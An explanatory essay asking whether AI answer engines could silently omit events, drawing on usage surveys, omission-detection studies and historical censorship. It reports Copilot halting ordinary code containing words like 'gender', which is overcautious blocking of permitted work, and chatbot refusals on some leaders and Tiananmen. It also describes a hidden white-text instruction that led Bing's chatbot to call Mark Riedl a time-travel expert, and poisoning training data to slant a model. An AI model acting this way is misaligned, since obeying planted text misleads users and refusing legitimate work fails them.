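# Silent omission and the open web: could AI answers become a form of censorship?

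## What changes when a chatbot answers instead of a list of links?

An answer engine is a service that replies to a question with text from a language model, with or without links to web pages. The best-known examples are ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries at the top of Google's results. Before they arrived, most people looked things up online with a search engine, which returns a ranked list of pages that other people wrote, and read the pages themselves.

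Critics argue that whoever runs an AI answer engine could leave an event out of its answers, and that readers who see only the finished text would have little reason to suspect a gap. They add that the shift from lists of links to answers may also weaken the websites and archives that a suspicious reader could check. Whether this counts as censorship depends partly on how the word is defined and partly on how search engines and chatbots work.

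### How a search engine handles a question about the news

Suppose police shoot at striking dockworkers in a port city. A local newspaper reports three deaths, a foreign news agency picks up the story, and the interior ministry publishes a statement that mentions only "disturbances". A week later, someone in another country types "what happened at the port strike" into a search engine.

The search engine did most of its work before the user asked the question. A crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, followed links from site to site and copied all three reports. Other software then added the copies to an index, which lists the pages where each word occurs, like the index at the back of a book. The search engine looks up the question in this index rather than searching the live web. Users don't see any of these steps. If the newspaper's site blocks crawlers, or if the search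 company has deleted the page from its index, the report won't appear in the results, and the user may not be told that it is missing.

The search engine then ranks the pages. In On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a US radio broadcast of May 2026, the host Meghna Chakrabarti traced Google's method to a 1996 idea that a page must be more useful if more pages link to it. Ranking formulas now combine links with many other signals, and search companies keep the details secret. Search was therefore never neutral. Few searchers will see a report ranked fortieth, and nobody outside the company can say exactly why it ranks there.

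Still, the reader sees a list in which each entry has a headline, the publisher's name and a line or two of the page's own text. The ministry's statement and the newspaper's report may appear one above the other, so that a reader notices the contradiction before clicking on anything. Anyone who opens the newspaper's page can read the full report in its reporters' own words, along with whatever else the paper has published on the strike.

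All of this presupposes the open web, meaning pages that anyone can publish, link to, crawl and read without one company's permission. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that publishers tolerated and even encouraged indexing because search engines sent them visitors, an exchange that answer engines may not continue.

### How an answer engine handles the same question

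Sadeddine and colleagues define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Given some text, the model yields a probability for each possible next word; software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Developers produce the model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust its billions of numerical parameters until it is good at predicting the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Whatever the model can reproduce about an event is a by-product of this training, so it has no entry for "port strike" that someone could look up, correct or find missing.

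Pretraining text also stops at a date called the training cutoff, so it contains nothing about last week's shooting. A strike from five years ago predates the cutoff, but if only a handful of pages covered it, the model may reproduce little or nothing about it. Sadeddine and colleagues note that developers do not usually share full details of the training text, so users cannot easily tell whether an event is missing because of the cutoff or because few pages covered it.

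Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its replies, a stage called post-training. This shapes the model's tone and what it declines to discuss. Users don't see the samples or the ratings.

When somebody asks about the port, two more texts are added to the question. One is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions about what kind of answer to give and what to avoid, which users do not usually see. The other comes from retrieval, in which the software turns the question into one or more searches, fetches some matching pages and adds their text to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Retrieval lets an answer engine cover events after the training cutoff, but it also keeps the hidden steps of the older search system. According to Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search?* (2026), a post by a web-traffic measurement firm, most AI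 search products still depend on traditional search indexes for current information, so a newspaper that is missing from the index will be missing from the answer too.

Suppose retrieval returns five pages: the ministry's statement, three articles that paraphrase it and the news agency's report. The model condenses them into perhaps 150 words in a uniform tone. The summary may include the three deaths, or it may omit them because four of the five pages don't mention them or because an instruction favours official sources. The user sees the summary and, in many products, a few links, but not the searches, the pages that retrieval passed over or the sentences the model left out.

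A search engine selects and orders documents. The main change with an answer engine is that it also selects which facts from those documents to include and words the answer itself.

On air, Chakrabarti asked Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of Google search, whether the Supreme Court's rulings on the Voting Rights Act were good or bad for American democracy. The reply described the question as a matter of intense national debate and gave a few short arguments on each side, which she found very basic. Evidence for the claim that the rulings hurt democracy was behind a tiny icon that led to an Instagram page. A more familiar list of links, including The Washington Post, Wikipedia and the National Constitution Center, appeared on the right side of the screen. The sources were still available, but readers had to look past a finished answer to find them. Chakrabarti's guest on On Point,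 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain, argued that the page's design discourages people from doing so.

Germain also conceded that for many questions, a direct answer serves people better than hunting for one fact on a random web page. Chakrabarti's other test, a request for somewhere to have lunch, went well. The same software handles both kinds of request, although omitting a restaurant does the reader little harm and omitting a shooting is more serious.

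### Refusals, silent omissions and two senses of "censorship"

An answer engine can fail to tell the user about the port shooting in two ways. A refusal is an open failure to answer, such as an error message or the sentence "I can't discuss that". The user learns that something is off limits and can look elsewhere. A silent omission leaves a relevant fact out of an answer without any sign that it is missing. For example, a fluent paragraph could accurately describe the dockworkers' wage demands, the length of the strike and the date the cranes restarted without mentioning the dead. Some researchers call refusals "hard censorship" and silent omissions "soft censorship".

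The weak point in the definition of a silent omission is the word "relevant", because every summary leaves things out. If someone asks when the port reopened, an answer that gives the date without mentioning the shooting omits nothing that matters to the question. The same answer would badly serve someone who asked what happened there. Any claim that an answer engine omits things therefore depends on a disputable judgement about what a fair answer would include.

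The definition doesn't depend on intention either. The paragraph about wages and cranes could result from an operator's instruction, a blocked crawler, a poor choice of pages at the retrieval stage or a limit on the length of answers, and the user couldn't tell which.

That is why the word "censorship" causes trouble. Writers use it in two senses. In the narrow sense, it means deliberate suppression, in which an official, company or editor acts to keep people from learning something. In the broad sense, it covers any systematic gap in what people can find out, whether or not anyone intended it. The broad sense has some merit, since a reader who never hears of the shooting is equally uninformed whatever the cause. But it also counts people who merely built a mediocre retrieval system as censors, which makes real censors harder to identify. In the sections that follow, "censorship" means deliberate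 suppression unless the text notes that a study uses the word more broadly, and "omission" means a gap that is accidental or whose cause is unknown.

Comparing an answer with a fair account of the event is enough to show an omission. Proving censorship in the narrow sense also requires evidence of a purpose, such as an instruction, a blocklist or a pattern too regular to be accidental.

### How many people rely on answer engines

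OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, though *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) noted that Alphabet gave no figure for daily use. Google's search page reaches even more people. In May, Google reported over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary results, and over a billion for AI Mode (Search Engine Journal, *People Aren’t Leaving Google For AI. They’re Using Both*, 2026).

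A "user" in such counts is not necessarily a distinct person. In December 2026, Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* drew attention to a footnote in a 2025 ChatGPT usage study by researchers from OpenAI and universities. The study identified logged-in users by their credentials and everyone else by browser cookies, so one person who has two accounts, or who uses a phone and a laptop without logging in, may count twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts users this way.

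Surveys avoid that problem. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February. In it, 49% said they use chatbots, and about a quarter of all adults use them daily. The most common use was searching for information, at 42% of adults. Only 13% get news from chatbots, the use closest to the port example. More adults, 60%, said they read AI summaries in search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they ever had. Chatbot use varies a good deal with age, and roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use one. Around three in ten adults said chatbots make them better informed, and 5% said worse informed.

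Most ChatGPT users still use Google, which suggests that people are not abandoning search for chatbots. Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT's users also used Google in September 2025. The share was the same in May 2026, although visits to AI services had grown by 70% in a year. (The counts that Search Engine Journal gave for March to May, 461 million out of 494 million, work out nearer to 93%.) Far fewer of Google's users visit ChatGPT. Search Engine Land's *Nearly all ChatGPT users still rely on Google* put the share at 14.3% in August 2025.

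This is decent evidence against the idea that a large population already relies on chatbot answers alone, but weak evidence about anything more detailed. The overlap counts people regardless of what they ask, so a single Google search in a month, perhaps for a shop's opening hours, is enough to make someone a Google user. Similarweb warns that a person could send a growing share of certain kinds of questions to ChatGPT without changing the overlap. Its data also leave out desktop apps and AI features inside other software, where it thinks AI is most likely to replace search.

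A Bocconi University working paper, summarised by Search Engine Journal, followed US households on desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. Households that gained access to ChatGPT's web search made on average 9.4% fewer ordinary searches than before, and 17% fewer after 20 weeks. A stricter comparison, between people who got access earlier and people who got it later, roughly halved both figures. The share of households using Google held steady at about 49%, so people kept using Google but searched less.

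People worried about omissions may do better to use a chatbot together with a search engine. In a 2025 field study of 308 US Chrome users, as summarized by Search Engine Journal, sessions that combined the two lasted longer and covered more sites than chatbot-only sessions. The study does not establish that chatbots narrow anyone's reading, because people may use the chatbot alone for easy questions. It does suggest that some users ask a chatbot a question and consult no other source.

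Monthly user totals also don't show how often people use a product. AI Mode has a billion monthly users worldwide, but before an experiment by Stephanie Wang and colleagues, it handled only 0.6% of Google searches by the 1,100 US Chrome users who took part. When the researchers sent nearly every search to AI Mode for a week, the share of participants who used Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo rose by 11.2 percentage points, and ratings of trust and satisfaction fell. The participants were younger and better educated than Americans overall, and a week is a short time to form or lose a habit. Still, other search engines were available and some participants turned to them, which is hard to reconcile with strong dependence.

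None of these sources measures dependence directly. That would require knowing how often people read an AI answer about an event and nothing else about it, and Search Engine Journal found no dataset that follows individuals from task to task across Google, AI Mode, ChatGPT and Gemini over a long period. Comparing "Google" with "AI" is also becoming less meaningful as Google combines the two. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described "one seamless search experience across AI Overviews and AI Mode", and by November Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, was describing AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search as becoming a single product. Similarweb estimates that AI Overviews already appear on more than 40% of US searches. A ChatGPT user who goes to Google to check what happened at the port counts towards the reassuring 95%, but may find another AI summary there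 based on the same few pages.

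## Why might an omission in an answer go unnoticed?

The fear that an event could drop out of AI answers without anyone noticing rests on five premises:

1. A few companies write the answers that a very large number of people read.
2. Those companies can leave facts out.
3. A fluent answer gives no sign that a fact is missing.
4. People who get an answer stop checking other sources.
5. The independent sources that would expose the gap lose readers and money, and eventually fade.

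Critics rarely write out all five premises, and a reader can accept some without the rest. Only the strongest conclusion, that an event could vanish from public knowledge for good, needs all five. If independent sources survive, most people may still miss an omission, but a historian or a rival newspaper can find it later. If readers keep checking answers, a company whose AI omits a shooting risks embarrassment within days.

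### Who makes the argument

In 2024, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Judith Donath, who studies online communities, wrote in *It's the End of the Web as We Know It* that readers are already "in the dark" about how a chatbot makes its decisions and won't know if someone has manipulated its answers. They had mostly outsiders in mind, such as companies and lobby groups that would hire specialists to get their preferred facts into answers. They gave the example of the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who added a line to his website in white text on a white background, telling Microsoft's Bing to mention that he was a time travel expert. Human visitors couldn't see the line, but Bing's chatbot soon described him that way. Schneier and Donath also predicted that writers who lost their audience to chatbots would leave the open web for small, closed groups.

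Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and Yampolskiy (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *The Right to Be Remembered*. The title reverses the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people demand the erasure of data about themselves. They accept that search engines also omit and distort, but argue that an answer engine reduces many perspectives to one authoritative text. In their view, this leaves people less able or less inclined to compare alternatives and gives a few vendors power over what society remembers.

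They worry most about people with few digital records, such as researchers outside prestigious institutions and authors who don't write in English. They cite a study of 496,665 biomedical articles from 1966 to 2015, of which only about 40% had a DOI, a permanent identifier that helps software find a paper. Almost none of the articles from Russia, Ukraine and Thailand had one. The study is evidence about databases and doesn't show that any chatbot left those articles out. Their remedy is contentious because they would generally put society's interest in a complete record above an individual's claim to have accurate personal data erased.

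The web developer Baldur Bjarnason makes a more political argument in *Poisoning for propaganda*. He argues that a business that builds language models into its work gives the models' makers an "ideology" dial for its writing, which they could turn at any time. He cites GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which stopped working on code that contained words such as "gender"; one programmer complained that it stopped at the variable name "trans_time". "You won't notice when the censorship kicks in," Bjarnason writes, but some programmers did notice and complained on a public forum, because Copilot had visibly stopped. He expects future interference to be subtler, with a small number of texts chosen for the training data so that a model portrays a given word negatively. This concern is more about slanted wording than missing events, but both depend on the same kind of concealment.

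Someone who dislikes the first search result can pick another, and those choices help the search company improve its ranking. An answer engine gives no second result. When it also gives no links, the user has to trust the model. Sadeddine and colleagues, whose survey of answer engines covers 15 kinds of problem, call this a "source barrier". Even so, they conclude that language models mainly amplify problems the web already had. The only problem they consider at least partly new is that websites may lose the visitors who give them a reason to publish.

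### A few companies write the answers, and they can leave things out

The claim of concentration looks sound for answer engines in general, since ChatGPT and Gemini each have more than a billion users, but it is weaker for news. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism describes people who get news directly from chatbots as "a small but growing share of the public". The Global Investigative Journalism Network reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in the institute's 2026 survey, and the marketing news site PPC Land reports that 1% of respondents called chatbots their main way of getting news.

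The premise would be false if people spread their questions over many separately built models with different gaps, or if they still got most of their information elsewhere. The number of apps is a poor measure of how many separate models people use. Sadeddine and colleagues distinguish the developers who train a model from the providers who offer it to the public, and a hundred providers may sell access to the same model. Any gap in that model will appear in all hundred services unless retrieval fills it.

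Few people dispute that companies can withhold facts. According to Zhavoronkov and colleagues, a vendor can withhold them when it chooses the training text, filters topics, shapes the model's preferences in post-training and decides whether users see citations or several viewpoints. Sadeddine and colleagues cite the Chinese model DeepSeek, which refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

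A refusal is easier to engineer than a silent omission, though. To hide the shooting at the port, a model would have to discuss the strike fluently without ever mentioning the deaths, however users phrased the question. If it kept mentioning them anyway, the company's power to omit would be much less useful. There is some reason to expect this. Zhavoronkov and colleagues note that removing a fact from a trained model's parameters is expensive and imperfect, and may damage the rest of the model. Bjarnason thinks users can bypass hidden instructions fairly easily, but only if they know the instructions exist.

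### A fluent answer shows no gap

If an answer gives the wrong number of deaths, a suspicious reader can look it up, but if the answer leaves out the deaths entirely, the reader has no claim to check. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that automated fact-checkers have the same limitation. They mostly test whether the source supports the claims in a summary, so a summary can pass even if it omits the most important fact.

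Their alternative starts from the source document. Suppose the news agency's report gives a death toll of three. The method changes "three" to another plausible number and leaves the summary alone. A language model then scores how probable the summary is given each version of the report. The summary should be less probable given the altered report if it mentions the three deaths, and about as probable if it omits them. A small value of Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′) therefore suggests an omission, where S is the summary, X and X′ are the original and altered reports, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word).

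On 80 pairs of summaries, one with the chosen fact and one without, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best alternative that used only the text scored 0.64. The method's score fell to 0.59–0.62 after a correction for the effect of harmless rewording. More importantly for the port example, somebody has to supply the report and name the fact to look for, which an unsuspecting reader can't do.

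Asking a second AI to review the answer doesn't solve the problem either. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI reviewers on clinical notes that software drafts from conversations between doctors and patients. They made flawed copies of good notes, some with one fact missing and some with a fact added or altered, and checked whether the reviewers rated the flawed copies lower. Eight reviewer designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, where 0.5 is chance. Performance improved when the reviewer first listed every fact in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

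People may be better at noticing omissions when they know what to expect. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted errors. But physicians know what a clinical note should contain, while someone asking about a strike in a foreign port usually doesn't know what the answer should cover.

Readers who have no list of the relevant facts can feel adequately informed when they have seen only half of them. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 Americans to read about a school whose water supply was drying up and to recommend whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral fact. The others read the neutral fact and the arguments on one side only. Participants who read only one side rated their information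 just as adequate as the control group did, and they were slightly more confident in their recommendations (71 versus 65 on a 100-point scale). Yet support for merging was 33 percentage points higher than in the control group among people who read only the arguments for it, and 32 points lower among those who read only the arguments against.

Half of the people given one-sided articles then read the arguments they had missed. Enough of them changed their minds that the group favoured merging about as often as the control group did. Nobody in the study used a chatbot, and the school was hypothetical, so the effects may differ in size for AI answers about real events. But the experiment supports the premise that readers don't notice when information is missing, and it suggests that a second source can undo much of the harm.

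A reader would notice an omission if something alerted them to it. An answer engine could report that its sources disagree about casualties, or that it couldn't open the local newspaper's page. According to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, prompting people to consider missing information reduces their tendency to judge only by the information they are given. But a company that wanted to hide the shooting would not give readers that prompt.

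### People stop checking

The best behavioural evidence comes from Google's results pages. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. When a page had an AI Overview, people clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

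These differences held when the researchers controlled for features of the search, such as its length and whether it began with a question word. But the study was observational, so it can't establish that the overviews caused people to stop. The researchers also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the searches, so some people may have seen a different page. Even without an overview, roughly 85 visits in 100 led to no click on a result, so many people weren't opening sources before AI summaries arrived.

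Chatbot users seem to click somewhat more, though still not much. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates of the systems tested, with participants hovering over about 22% of references and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction was still high. People who intend to verify an answer may not do so. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), a diary study that compared ChatGPT with Google, three entries mentioned a plan to verify something but described no checking.

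Click-through rates look higher in surveys. GIJN reports that 42% of chatbot users in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey always or often click through to the original news source. PPC Land, describing the same survey, puts the figure at 4%, compared with 19% for search results. Both figures could be correct if the 4% is a share of all respondents, since 10% use chatbots for news and 42% of that group is about 4% of the total. In that case, the gap between 4% and 19% may mostly reflect how many more people use search. People's reported habits may also differ from what browsing records would show.

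Low click rates do not show that people never check answers, because they may reasonably accept an answer about opening hours and look further when a question matters. The premise would be false if readers looked further when asking about disputed events. None of these studies separates out questions about disputed events.

### What five pages add to one answer

Each additional independent source makes a reader less likely to miss an omitted fact. Suppose that any account of the port strike, whether a web page or an AI answer, has a 0.5 probability of leaving out the deaths. Someone who reads one answer will miss them half the time, while someone who reads five independent pages will miss them only if all five leave them out, which has a probability of 0.5⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

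| What the person reads | Chance of missing the deaths |
|---|---|
| One AI answer | 50% |
| One web page | 50% |
| Two independent pages | 25% |
| Five independent pages | 3% |
| Five pages that repeat two original reports | 25% |
| Five pages from a ranking system that hides the deaths from all five half the time | 50% |

The comparison is biased toward search because it assumes that the user reads all five pages. A user who opens only the top result is as likely to miss the deaths as one who reads the answer, except that other headlines on the results page may mention them. The comparison also assumes that an answer engine omits facts as often as a single page does. An engine that fetched five independent pages and reported every important fact in them would miss the deaths only 3% of the time, and the user wouldn't have to read the pages. Real products would have to be measured to find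 out how they compare.

The advantage of reading five pages also depends on the pages omitting facts independently of one another. Suppose that half the time, a search company's ranking system buries every page about the strike that mentions the deaths, and the other half it buries none. Each of the top five results still has a 0.5 chance of omitting the deaths, but now they all omit them together, so someone who reads all five still has a 50% chance of missing them. If the system always buried such pages, reading all five would never help.

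Even a small risk of shared failure matters. If one cause removes the deaths from all five pages with probability c, and the pages otherwise fail independently, the chance of missing them is c + (1 − c)/32. If c is 0.1, that chance is about 13%, about four times what it would be if all the failures were independent.

Copying has a similar effect, even without a ranking system. *You Don't Need a Ministry of Truth to Build a Memory Hole* imagines 458 documents on a disputed event, 417 of which support one interpretation. Of those, 290 go back to a single wire-service report, 92 to one organisation's statement, and the remaining 35 cite one another. The 41 documents on the other side include several independent primary sources, so counting documents favours the wrong side. In the port example, four of the five pages are the ministry's statement and three paraphrases of it, and the fifth is the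 news agency's independent report. The five links therefore provide only two accounts, which raises the risk of missing the deaths from 3% to 25%.

### Independent sources fade

Under the same assumptions, each independent account that disappears doubles the chance that a diligent reader misses the deaths, from about 3% with five accounts to 6% with four and 12.5% with three.

Sadeddine and colleagues describe how answer engines might cause such losses. If users no longer visit websites, commercial publishers lose advertising or subscription revenue, charities such as Wikimedia lose the chance to ask for donations, and hobbyists no longer know whether anyone reads their work. Some would then publish less or stop. Answer engines would eventually get worse too, since they depend on the same pages, so AI companies have a reason to help publishers survive. Sadeddine and colleagues present this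 scenario as an extrapolation and say it is too early to judge whether it will happen.

Some of the loss has nothing to do with AI. Zhavoronkov and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the median web address stops working after about a decade. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, call the effect of language models on how people move around the web "an open empirical question", so it is unclear whether AI adds to the loss. The premise would be false if publishers found other income, if answer engines sent people to sites they would not otherwise have visited, or if archives kept usable copies of what disappeared. A single surviving report can expose an omission if someone knows where to find it.

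### Suppression, caution and accident

People who share the general worry may fear quite different things about an answer such as the paragraph on the port strike, which covers wages and cranes but not the dead.

The omission may be deliberate. A ministry might ask the AI company to keep the deaths out of its answers, or an executive who sympathises with the ministry might order this without being asked. Bjarnason mainly warns about this kind of willing participation.

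Company caution is less sinister. Nobody at the company minds if users learn about the deaths, but its lawyers fear a lawsuit or a ban in the country concerned, so it tells the model to avoid unproven allegations against the police. Bjarnason observes that keyword blocking suits a company that worries about legal liability but is otherwise indifferent to the censorship. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to advise it on content moderation, found a pattern that may reflect such caution. AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported the Board's finding that Anthropic's Claude would make a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles but declined to do the same for Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. Users could see those refusals, but the same caution inside a longer answer might produce a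 silent omission.

An omission may also be accidental, caused for example by a blocked crawler or a poor choice of pages. *You Don't Need a Ministry of Truth to Build a Memory Hole* opens with the author's search for a 45-minute television interview from 2012 with a sitting president. Summaries and quotations were easy to find, but the recording was not. The author doesn't suspect a plot, since broadcast rights change hands and video platforms close.

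These causes can overlap. A company may drop a subject because it expects a government to complain, and the government gets the result it wants without asking. The causes also call for different responses. Exposing a secret order, for example, wouldn't help a newspaper whose pages a crawler can't reach.

The reader of one answer can't tell whether an omission comes from suppression, caution or accident, because all three can produce the same paragraph. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance of suppression at 10%, of caution at 30% and of accident at 60%. If each cause is equally likely to produce that paragraph, reading it should leave those figures unchanged. Bjarnason argues similarly that negative responses to every question about feminism would not prove a model was deliberately slanted, because without the training data nobody can rule out an ordinary bias in the text.

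Evidence about the cause of an omission has to come from outside the answer. One way to get it is to compare models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) counts an omission when a model leaves out something that 80% of the models mention in describing the same political figure. Several models with high omission rates also wrote shorter answers on average, so brevity may explain some of the omissions. The rule also can't detect a fact that most models leave out. Another way is to examine the visible reasoning a model writes before it answers, as *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) did with DeepSeek.

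A third option is to ask the governments that might have applied pressure. The Oversight Board tried this in the summer of 2026, filing freedom of information requests in five countries about official attempts to influence chatbots. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026), written by a member of the Board, reports that all five declined.

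## What did earlier censors gain by hiding their work?

An AI company can change its model's answers without contacting anyone who read the old ones, but the publishers of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* couldn't do that with a printed book. Abraham Brumberg, editor of the US government journal *Problems of Communism*, recalled that the biography of Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, in the fifth volume praised him as "the great son of the Georgian people". Beria fell from power in the summer of 1953. Early the next year, the publishers wrote to subscribers, who already had the volume. *Time* reported that the publishers recommended cutting out pages 21 to 24 and a portrait "with scissors or a razor blade", and enclosed replacement pages. These included pictures of the Bering Sea, which is close to Beria in the alphabet. According to iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding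 Tutorial*, the entry on the sea grew about tenfold.

The publishers gained a consistent encyclopedia wherever people complied. But their letter drew every subscriber's attention to the article they wanted gone, and an American magazine described it about a week later. Anyone who kept the old pages had both the biography and proof that somebody had tried to remove it.

Leaving something out of a new edition is easier than cutting it from an old one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stalin's purges omitted in new Soviet encyclopedia* (1982) reported that the newest edition of the official encyclopedia dropped all mention of Stalin's mass purges, although Soviet leaders had denounced them in 1956. This is close to a silent omission in an AI answer. Foreign readers could recognise the omission because Western historians had written their own accounts of the purges. Decades of political editing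 also made the work difficult for the encyclopedia's makers, who said in the Los Angeles Times' *When Facts Become Fiction* (1991) that they wanted to tell the truth but no longer knew what it was.

George Orwell imagined a more thorough system in his novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), whose main character rewrites old newspapers and drops unwanted papers into a "memory hole" that leads to a furnace. Writers on AI often borrow the phrase to describe what they fear, but a novel isn't evidence that anyone can erase records so completely. Orwell's ministry can replace every copy of a newspaper, whereas the Soviet publishers had to ask their readers to do the cutting.

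### The Qianlong Emperor's library

The Qianlong Emperor, who ruled China in the eighteenth century, had more power over existing copies. On his orders, over 3,800 scholars compiled the *Siku Quanshu*, or *Complete Library in Four Sections*, between 1772 and 1783. Local officials collected books from families and sent them to an editorial office. Bai, Jia and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Suppression and Resilience under Censorship*, count more than 13,000 titles, of which the editors copied about 3,500 in full, listed another 6,700 or so in the index and banned about 3,100. The emperor's Qing dynasty was Manchu, while most of the people it ruled were Han Chinese, and bans were most common in subjects that touched on the dynasty's right to rule. One banned book described battles against Qing troops at the end of the previous dynasty.

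The project looks like an early version of the answer engine, since one office gathered the country's books and decided what later readers should find in them. The editors altered passages in some of the books they kept, and a reader of the library's copy would see no sign of the change. But scribes made only seven official copies of the collection, so it could hardly replace ordinary books for most people. Some historians also regard the library as mainly a literary project, and the book bans of the same period as largely separate.

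The bans themselves were public. Officials recruited citizens to help with their searches and often looked for books that weren't on the official list. Most owners of banned books went unpunished, but about 100 prosecutions took place during the emperor's reign, and some ended in the execution of authors, publishers and members of their families.

To find out how this affected later publishing, Bai and colleagues collected data on 161,007 titles from the 1660s to the 1940s and sorted them into 50 traditional subject categories. They compared categories where the editors had banned a large share of the books with categories where the editors had banned few. The two groups had followed similar trends for eleven decades before the project. From the 1770s to the 1830s, publication fell in the heavily banned categories. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of banned books was associated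 with an 18% drop in titles. The gap closed after the 1840s, as wars weakened the state. The recovery began in ports that foreign powers had forced open and in other places along the coast and the Yangtze River.

Bai and colleagues conclude that publishers and authors censored themselves, avoiding whole subjects because they couldn't tell exactly where the limits lay. The destruction of books explains little of the decline in publishing. Banned books that survived had much the same effect on later publishing as those that disappeared, and most of the decline came from titles that did not closely resemble the banned ones. Some of the trade may also have moved out of the censors' reach. *The Formation and Evolution of Book Censorship in the Qing Dynasty* connects the campaign with the decline of publishing around major cities and the rise of remote centres such as Sibao.

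The emperor's visible censorship held back publishing for about 70 years, long after his reign had ended. He needed to frighten only the people who wrote, printed and owned books, and he had the power to have them killed.

### Fear, friction and flooding

That approach is harder to apply to hundreds of millions of internet users. The political scientist Margaret Roberts studies what the Chinese government does instead. Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, divided its methods into three:

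- **Fear** is the threat of punishment, which the government aims mainly at journalists, activists and people with large online followings.
- **Friction** makes information slower, dearer or more awkward to get without putting it completely out of reach. The best-known example is the Great Firewall, which blocks selected foreign websites for people in mainland China. Deleting social media posts is another.
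- **Flooding** buries unwelcome information under other material. Roberts and her co-authors estimate that government workers write about 448 million distracting posts a year, with the most activity around crises.

In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts describes another form of friction, in which the government reorders search results so that some never appear. This is directly relevant to search and AI answers.

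Roberts compares friction to a tax. People in China can get past the Firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes their traffic through a computer abroad, but this takes time and money. Surveys found that only about 3–5% of urban residents used one. Among internet users who knew they could evade the Firewall but didn't, many said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much bother, while very few said they were afraid.

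Friction works better when people don't notice it, because a visible block can make them want the information more. In an interview with The Monkey Cage (2018), Roberts explained that visible censorship signals that the government has something to hide. The increased interest that can result is known as the Streisand effect, after the singer whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

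Her book *Censored* describes two tests of the idea. The first compared pairs of similar social media users who had written similar posts, only one of which censors had removed. Users whose posts had been removed were more likely to keep writing about the subject and to complain about censorship. In the second, people tried to open an online article, and some saw a notice that it was blocked. Those who saw the notice were more likely to keep looking for information about the topic and less likely to support internet regulation afterwards.

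People don't react this way to a deleted post they never knew existed. Roberts reports that only about half of the internet users in a survey of urban China knew of the Great Firewall, and that many people who run into a block may blame a computer fault. Deletions still affect what people discuss. Fewer censors work at weekends, so posts written on Fridays tend to survive longer, and *Censored* reports that discussion of sensitive events lasts longer when the events happen at a weekend.

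An AI model's refusal is like the page that announces a block, and a silent omission is like the missing post. If chatbot users react as Roberts's subjects did, a company trying to hide the port shooting would do better to leave out the deaths than to refuse to discuss the strike.

### What happened when China blocked Instagram

On 29 September 2014, three days after sit-in protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. It was reportedly worried about pictures of police using tear gas. Roberts and William Hobbs found that the block reduced Instagram use but also prompted people to download VPNs. The two researchers believe these downloads numbered in the millions.

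The researchers identified evaders partly by location tags, since anyone who posted to Instagram from mainland China after the block had to be evading the Firewall. They sampled 419,279 tagged posts from that September and October. An average of 6,368 different people a day appeared in the sample before the block and 3,376 afterwards, or 53% as many. Most of those who remained seem to have been new to evasion, because VPNs suddenly became popular. One, VPN Express, rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China.

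People who use a VPN to reach Instagram can also reach other blocked sites. China had blocked Twitter since 2009, but on the day it blocked Instagram, the rate of new Twitter sign-ups from the mainland rose by more than 600%. Blocked pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia received about 160,000 extra views. Some of the largest increases were for pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and China's past leaders, which longtime VPN users would have had little reason to look up that week. However, the Wikipedia figures cover readers worldwide, so they can't show how many were in China.

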